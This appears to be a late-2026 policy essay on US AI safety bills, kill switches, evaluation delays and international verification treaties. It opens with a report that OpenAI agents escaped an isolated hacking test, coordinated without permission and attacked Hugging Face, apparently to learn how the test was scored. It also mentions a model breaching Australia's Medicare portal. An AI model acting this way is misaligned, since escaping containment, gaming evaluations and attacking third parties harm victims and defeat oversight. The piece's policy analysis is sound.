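According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability in which they were supposed to stay isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other without permission and about 700 had joined in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to work out how the test was scored.

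The Kill Switch Act appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, but as introduced it would probably not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that covered systems are those offered to third parties. The breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. A government lawyer could argue that the incident left the test when the agents reached a real company's computers, but the model's unreleased status would still be a problem. Congress could fix both definitions with short amendments, for example by exempting a test only if its effects stay within the test environment.

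The other proposals might have helped before, during or after the attack.

Preventing the attack would have required making sure beforehand that the agents couldn't get out. A rule requiring approval before release, like MONITOR's or Jayapal's, would not by itself have applied, because OpenAI wasn't releasing the model. Gottheimer and Lawler's review has the same gap. SAFE comes closer because its evaluators would test models before internal deployment. But if running a model in a test does not count as deployment, the breach could have happened before the evaluators could object. A government evaluator might also have run much the same test, and the British institute's experience with Mythos 5 shows that government tests can go wrong too. SAFE's standards would therefore have to cover how developers and evaluators isolate models during tests, as well as whether the models pass.

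FRONTIER's July text requires large developers to explain how they secure their weights and how they decide whether to use a model internally. A verification organisation would then assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Such an organisation might have noticed the weak isolation if it had looked at the test environment.

No halt order could have worked during the attack, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed sooner, but only if they had been watching internal tests. For an attack that lasts three days, automatic monitoring would help more than an official with emergency powers.

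FRONTIER would probably have required a report after the attack. The July text counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident and, unlike the state laws, does not require death or injury. It excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but has no such exception for loss of control. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that it had kept control of the model even if some agents had misbehaved. The revised version is supposed to expand incident reporting.

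An emergency order against the model would have been harder to justify. FRONTIER sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, as the state laws do. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) found that none of the incidents the leading AI companies had disclosed by early November had reached that scale. Because the test covers harm that could happen, officials could still have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face might attack a power grid next. OpenAI would have replied that the agents were trying to get information about a test score. A sensible law would let officials restrict a model after a serious loss of control without having to predict a catastrophe.

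SAFE's liability rule fits the case best because Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI had not intended the attack. Hugging Face might have been able to claim compensation without showing exactly which precaution OpenAI had neglected, though this depends on the final wording. Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy have also introduced a separate bill on liability for hacking by AI agents. Existing law also offers some recourse. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attacks.

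SAFE would probably have done the most to address this breach, and FRONTIER would have made it harder to keep secret, but neither was certain to prevent it. The incident shows why laws should apply before a company releases a model.

### Wrong decisions

Any authority will sometimes block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. Suppose that 2 of every 100 models are too dangerous to release, and that its evaluators catch 90 percent of these but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the other 98. They would then block about 12 models, of which about 10 are harmless.

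Whether the system does more good than harm depends on what its mistakes cost. If wrongly blocking a model costs society $1 billion, the false alarms cost $9.8 billion. If releasing a dangerous model causes $100 billion of damage on average, the evaluators prevent $180 billion of damage, and the system is well worth having. If a dangerous model causes only $5 billion of damage, they prevent $9 billion, and the system does slightly more harm than good. Strict checks therefore make sense for catastrophic dangers and much less sense for ordinary ones. A second round of tests on the blocked models would also help, since it could clear many of the harmless ones within weeks.

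Regulators can also err in deciding which models to check. FRONTIER covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the July text lets the under secretary raise this threshold but not lower it. That protects small developers from a regulator that wants to expand its powers. But if better methods allow an equally dangerous model to be built with a tenth of the computing power, bringing it under the law would require a new act of Congress.

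### Eighteen months

Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

The delay gives the authority time to hire evaluators, write standards, hear objections and agree on how to handle trade secrets. If it starts before it can tell a good test from a bad one, companies will spend months satisfying rules that the authority soon has to replace.

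How much the delay matters depends on how fast AI improves. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that limits on recursive self-improvement need to be in place within nine months at most, because AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027. If he is right, SAFE's growth limits would arrive far too late. If AI takes another ten years to reach that point, waiting 18 months for better rules would do little harm. Nobody can be confident about either date, which is a reason to put the simplest duties into force first. Developers already know how to report an attack by their agents, and they can tighten the security of their weights without a new science of evaluation. SAFE's early emergency powers are a step in this direction, but officials would have to use them before most of the evaluation system existed.

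### Power in one official's hands

Stricter rules give officials power over some of the most valuable companies in the world. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, then forced the company to withdraw its models that June. A president who dislikes a company could use a halt order to punish it, or threaten one to get something unrelated to safety.

Bullock, whom thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks rulemaking and emergency shutdowns are the powers such a president could abuse most easily. He notes that these are also the two areas where Anthropic's draft is much weaker than FRONTIER. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be stopped, and a federal judge in Washington would have to agree. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent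 danger.

Anthropic has an interest in limiting the government's power to shut down its products, and thezvi accuses it of putting its business ahead of safety. Its concern that the government could abuse that power is still a good one. But a judge may need days to understand a technical dispute, and the agents' attack on Hugging Face took only three days.

A compromise would let an official stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it. The official would have to give written reasons that the company could challenge, even if some details stayed secret. The government could still act quickly, but a false alarm or a grudge would do less harm. Licensing needs similar safeguards, because an official can also punish a company by quietly failing to approve its model.

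### What Congress might pass

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections. Lau and colleagues report that the party will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily in the choices of more than half of voters.

Even so, a strict law faces two obstacles. The first is the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. If every Democrat votes in favour, four Republicans have to join them, which looks achievable. The second is a possible veto by President Trump, which takes two-thirds of each house to override. With every member voting and every Democrat in favour, at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to oppose him. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an override would be very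 hard at today's level of concern, or would require weakening the rules until they did little.

Few Republicans support the stricter bills so far. Maloy is the only Republican backing SAFE, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version of the FRONTIER Act he co-wrote. More than two dozen House members have formed a cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond to incidents. Members of Congress also disagree about who should be in charge. Some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law.

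Narrower measures are more likely to pass. Wiblin expects large majorities to support requiring companies to protect their model weights from foreign spies, and perhaps to support whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and kill switches. Congress could attach some of these measures to bills the government needs in order to keep running, which a president is more reluctant to veto. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

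Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, wants to pass his Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends in early January. The bill's supporters should fix its definitions first. A law that covers only released models and excludes attacks that begin in tests would let the government shut down the wrong models. It could also make a better law harder to pass, because members could say they had already dealt with rogue AI.

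Some Democrats feared that Republicans would use these last weeks to pass a weak law overriding state laws. Wiblin has heard in Washington that this is now very unlikely to happen before January. That leaves California free to act first. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and use, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Hadfield was one of the experts who advised on them, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

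None of this is law yet, and companies could challenge it in court. But Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses of the state legislature, which returns on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Californian rules could apply to most of the leading American developers without the president's signature.

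## Why national rules need international coordination

California's rules could cover most of the leading American developers, and a federal law could cover all of them, but neither would bind a company that trains its models in Hangzhou and sells nothing in the United States.

Even a company inside the country may be able to avoid its rules by moving computing work abroad. It could build its next data centre there, which takes years, or rent computing power in a country without safety rules, which may take only weeks. Lawmakers can make such a move less useful by applying the rules to any model sold in their country, wherever it was trained. But such a law would not cover a model that the company keeps abroad for its own use, and the model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was for internal use only.

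Model weights move between countries more easily than companies do. Once a developer publishes them, people anywhere can copy them, and no authority can recall the copies. A country that forbids its own companies to publish dangerous weights can't easily stop its residents from downloading a similar model released elsewhere. Harm also crosses borders. Australia had no say in how an American company isolated its agents, and a disease engineered with a model's help would spread beyond the country that had approved the model.

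### What a halt by the leader alone would do

The hardest problem is that foreign rivals may catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The estimate measures how long a Chinese model took to match a score that an American model had already reached on a combined index of benchmarks. It covers only released models and is now almost a year old. More recently, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States still has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

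When the leading country halts AI development, its lead shrinks by the length of the halt multiplied by its rivals' speed during the halt, measured as a share of their usual speed. If rivals trail by four months and keep up their usual pace, a six-month halt puts them two months ahead.

Followers may not keep up that pace, because they partly copy others' work. They can train their models on a stronger model's answers, or save money by trying only what has already worked for someone else. The table shows a six-month halt with and without this dependence on others' work.

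| Lag before the halt | Rivals keep their pace (r = 1) | Rivals slow to half their pace (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Rivals lead by 2 months | Leader keeps 1 month |
| 7 months | Leader keeps 1 month | Leader keeps 4 months |
| 14 months | Leader keeps 8 months | Leader keeps 11 months |

Rivals four months behind would overtake the leader in six months only if r is above two thirds. Nobody has measured r, and it would probably rise during a long halt as rivals learned to make progress without a leader to follow. By this reckoning, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would shorten the American lead by at most six weeks.

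In his 2023 defence of responsible scaling policies, Christiano thought that a pause on large training runs in the West alone, without a pause on new computing hardware, would have ambiguous effects on the risk of a global catastrophe. Some development would move to countries with laxer rules, and chips would continue to accumulate, so developers could advance faster once the pause ended.

If the stock of chips doubles every year, developers will have four times as many after a two-year pause, and a training run that would have taken 100 days will take 25. Dangerous abilities that might have appeared one by one over two years, with time to study each, could then appear within months. The pause could still help if researchers used it to learn how to make models safe, so its overall effect is unclear.

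One critic replied that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical analogue for such a hardware overhang. That is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect, though there have been few comparable pauses in which to observe it. Stopping the build-up would require limits on chip factories, and the most advanced are in Taiwan. So even a Western pause would need an agreement with other governments if it included hardware.

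### What one country can still achieve

National rules are still useful. The best-known rogue agents of 2026 came from American companies. If American developers accounted for 80 percent of the risk of a catastrophe and a law halved the risk they pose, the total risk would fall by 40 percent. The risk from foreign developers would have to triple to cancel that reduction.

A large market can also change what companies do abroad. A foreign developer that sells in the European Union risks fines based on its worldwide turnover, and it may find one set of safety procedures cheaper than two. This influence depends on how much the company wants European customers, so it is weakest over state laboratories and companies that earn their money at home.

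Some national rules, such as those that protect model weights from theft, help a country keep its lead in AI. Christiano did not want governments to wait for a treaty. He wrote that governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting domestic policies that would often cause temporary pauses in practice. His examples were requiring better safeguards before a company trains a larger model than any existing one, and limiting how quickly the computing power used for frontier models grows.

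### China's own rules

Chinese developers are regulated too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that are in one respect stricter than any American law. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release.

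The assessment mainly covers other dangers. A company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights, among other things. A recommended standard from April 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk, including unsafe content, commercial unfairness and unreliable service. A model could probably pass without anyone checking whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon.

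Chinese authorities take larger AI disasters seriously, at least in official documents. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A government-backed safety framework, updated that September, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it isn't binding.

Much of the rest is voluntary, as in the United States. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They promised to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves, but it did not publish the results. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require catastrophic risk evaluations and safety frameworks by law,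 much as California and New York require frameworks.

China's rules weaken the claim that Chinese companies would race ahead without restraint while Americans obeyed the law. But they give foreign governments little assurance, because outsiders can hardly see how officials apply them. An American president deciding whether to slow down would want evidence that China was slowing down too.

### What an agreement would have to contain

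Rival governments could rely on an agreement only if it had most of these parts:

- a limit that all parties can measure
- declarations of where the advanced chips are and which large training runs they are used for
- inspections to test the declarations
- a response to breaches that comes soon enough to matter
- reasons for countries to join and stay

Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter in which some employees who work on AI called for tools to verify that a slowdown is really happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The signatories wanted these tools built with international coordination.

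Proposals for a measurable limit usually cap the number of computing operations in a training run. A chip of the generation used to train many models in 2024 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, though developers get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. The table shows roughly how large a secret project would have to be to reach various limits in about three months, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

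| Limit | Chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations (California's threshold) | 30,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations (the European threshold) | 3,000 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 300 | 0.4 megawatts |

A secret project on the first scale would draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes, while one on the last scale would fit in an ordinary office building. A stricter limit therefore prevents more danger but is harder to verify. A fixed limit also becomes easier to evade over time, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity.

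### How inspectors could check, and how a country could cheat

Counting chips is the easiest part. Suppose a country declares a million advanced chips but has secretly moved 1 percent of them. If inspectors pick 300 at random from the register and ask to see them, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will be missing. But this method would not reveal chips that are not on the register, such as those a country bought before the register began, smuggled in or made in an undeclared factory.

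Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full account of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check whether the records match. A developer that trained a larger model than it had declared would then have to explain the hours of chip use that its declared training didn't account for.

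| Method | What it can show | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many chips a country should have | Older, smuggled and undeclared chips |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites; no view of what the chips compute |
| Random inspections | Whether declared chips are in place | Undeclared sites |
| Records kept by the chips, with partial repetition | Whether a training run matches its description | The owner may tamper with the chips; inspectors may learn secrets |
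| Devices that monitor or limit traffic between chips | Whether thousands of chips are working on one model | New training methods may need less traffic |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects and the intentions behind them | Staff in an authoritarian state risk prison |

Each method has gaps, but a cheat would have to get past several of them at once. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches, some based on hardware and others on people. They also warned that many of the technologies had not yet been built or seriously tested.

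Inspectors also have to detect an illegal training run before it finishes. If a run takes three months and inspectors come twice a year, a government can start after one visit and finish before the next. It can then copy the weights to a few hard drives, and taking away its chips would keep it from training another model but not from using the one it has. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor continuously or visit very often, and governments would have to decide in advance how to respond to a violation, for instance by cutting off the supply of chips.

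### A draft treaty against superintelligence

One group of researchers has drafted a full treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's law, so nobody could train a new model on the scale of today's frontier models, though people could keep using existing ones.

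Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used type, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Such a low threshold makes sense because, at the speed assumed above, 300 hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in only three months, while 16 would need about five years.

The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes verification harder, because better methods could let a developer build dangerous models below the limit. This would be the most intrusive part of the treaty, because a researcher can develop a better method with a modest number of chips, and inspectors would have to judge which ideas are dangerous.

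The agreement's designers admit that it would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also see some risk that it would help authoritarian governments, though less than the present course would. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence even more dangerous.

A narrower agreement could leave ordinary development unrestricted. Governments might agree only to protect model weights, report serious incidents and require tests before release. Such an agreement would be easier to accept and would need less surveillance, but it would do little to slow a race.

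### Lessons from nuclear inspections and the ozone layer

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared a proposed AI institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, declare their nuclear material and accept the agency's inspections. In return, they can share in civilian nuclear technology.

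The comparison fits partly because few countries can make the most advanced chips, just as few can enrich uranium, and inspectors can account for both chips and uranium. The agency has also learned how countries cheat. Before 1991 it mostly inspected the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme. The agency later gained wider access and began taking environmental samples, which can reveal traces of uranium or plutonium. North Korea showed the limits of inspection when it announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

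But a training run leaves no physical residue for inspectors to swab, and the same chips can train a dangerous model one week and translate web pages the next. A country that steals model weights can also copy them without limit, which it couldn't do with stolen plutonium. The politics also differ. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and mostly restrained countries that had none. An AI treaty would have to start by restraining the United States and China, which have the most to give up.

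In that respect, a closer precedent is the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles and inspected each other's sites. They agreed to this during the Cold War, which shows that rivals can accept inspections without being friends. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

The Montreal Protocol, also from 1987, phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Countries had an incentive to join because members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members and, from 1990, a common fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Governments tightened the limits step by step as the science and the substitutes improved, so they didn't have to settle everything at the start.

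Members of an AI agreement might sell advanced chips only to other members, help poorer countries test models, and begin with modest limits. The United States currently uses chips mainly to hold China back. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. Offering to relax these controls in return for inspections could give China a reason to join an agreement, though the offer would lose value as China's own chips improved.

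Ozone-depleting chemicals were easier to regulate than AI in two ways. Companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, but a less capable AI model is a poor substitute for a more capable one. Scientists could also detect violations by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret training run. When emissions of one banned chemical rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists noticed the increase in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China.

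### What governments have agreed so far

International agreements on frontier AI have so far been mostly statements of intent.

| Agreement | Who took part | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Shared concern about frontier risks; more cooperation on research |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, besides the companies that made commitments | Plans for cooperation between AI safety institutes |
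| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | Principles for open, inclusive and safe AI |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary initiatives, such as cooperation on research |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Calls for testing, shared reporting of incidents and a possible new institution |
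| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | The two governments | Further talks and a channel for incidents |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups at launch | Common evaluation methods and publication of non-sensitive results |

None of these creates a legal duty that a court or inspector could enforce. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does legally bind the countries that ratify it. But it aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on how dangerous a frontier model may be.

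The New Delhi declaration shows that an agreement can have many signatories and still mean little. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, conceded that its commitments might not be entirely substantial but thought it mattered most that countries were making commitments at all, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. He has a point if governments later make the promises firmer, but they had not done so after four summits in a little over two years.

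The network of AI safety institutes is more practical. Governments launched it in November 2024, without China, so that their technical experts could work together. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Common testing methods would matter for a treaty, because two countries cannot agree on a limit if their tests give different results for the same model. The network cannot require companies to hand over models, and the British institute has already found that access can easily end.

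### The call at the United Nations

Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. Twenty countries and the European Commission backed it. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also gives a total of 20 countries, counting Singapore and 19 others besides the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, incorrectly counted 21 plus the Commission.

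The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The last request is the most ambitious and the most cautiously worded. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency, names no thresholds and requires no tests. Governments would have to pass laws to make testing mandatory. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list, so the countries with the leading developers had promised nothing.

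France initiated the Paris Call a few weeks later, on 9 November. Fewer governments signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), but important companies also did, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In the version published as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to follow strict safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. The promise therefore requires little where no such standards exist.

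The French text of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the version the Canadian government published doesn't. The difference may be only a drafting slip, but verification is what would make an agreement more than another set of promises.

### Washington and Beijing

The talks between the United States and China matter more than any of these declarations, because those two countries lead in AI. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

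An incident channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no such attack was under way.

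Each government can use the channel to warn the other only about incidents it knows of. OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and almost two months to record the breach of the Medicare portal, so Washington could not have warned anyone in the meantime. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expected one likely trigger to be an AI agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. American state laws would not reliably require companies to report such an incident, because they mostly require reports only after death or injury. The channel therefore gives Congress another reason to pass a broader reporting duty.

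Before the November AI talks with China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if a model from its country was involved in a serious incident. Neither government had publicly explained who would answer the alerts or what they would do next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

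Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain the technology. It is unclear whether the separate AI talks due that month took place, or whether the channel has started to work. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

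Expectations for international coordination are modest. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. A public appeal asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines for AI by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left they are far from agreement.

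### Objections to global oversight

The US government objects to both the principle and the details of global AI governance. At the New Delhi summit, White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected it in any form, although the United States joined the summit's declaration. There are good reasons to be wary of a world regulator. It could be slow, and it might give governments that censor their citizens a vote on what American companies may build. Its inspectors could also pass on trade secrets, and a country that cheated successfully would gain an advantage over those that complied.

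These objections apply most strongly to a permanent body with broad powers over AI. They apply less to a narrow agreement in which two countries accept the same few limits and inspect each other, because neither has to obey a majority of other states. The administration's talks with China suggest that it accepts some coordination, as long as no outside authority can overrule it.

Supporters of binding rules face the more awkward objection that, if promises between companies fail because nobody enforces them, promises between countries may fail for the same reason. No world government can fine a country that breaks its promise, and a government in a close race to develop AI has much the same reason to continue as a company does.

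The parallel is only partial, because states can detect and punish cheating better than companies can, using intelligence agencies, trade sanctions and control over chip exports. States can also turn an international promise into national law. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed on limits, and each used its own laws and officials to enforce them on its own companies. But the declarations of 2023 to 2026 used none of these tools, so the objection applies to them almost in full.

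Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, fears that negotiations will become an excuse for delay. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on, and that Europe and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against hacking. He is right that governments should not wait, particularly since enforcing laws at home would also prepare them for an agreement. To check another country's declarations, a government needs inspectors who understand data centres, tests that work and a record of its own companies' chips, and few governments have any of these yet.
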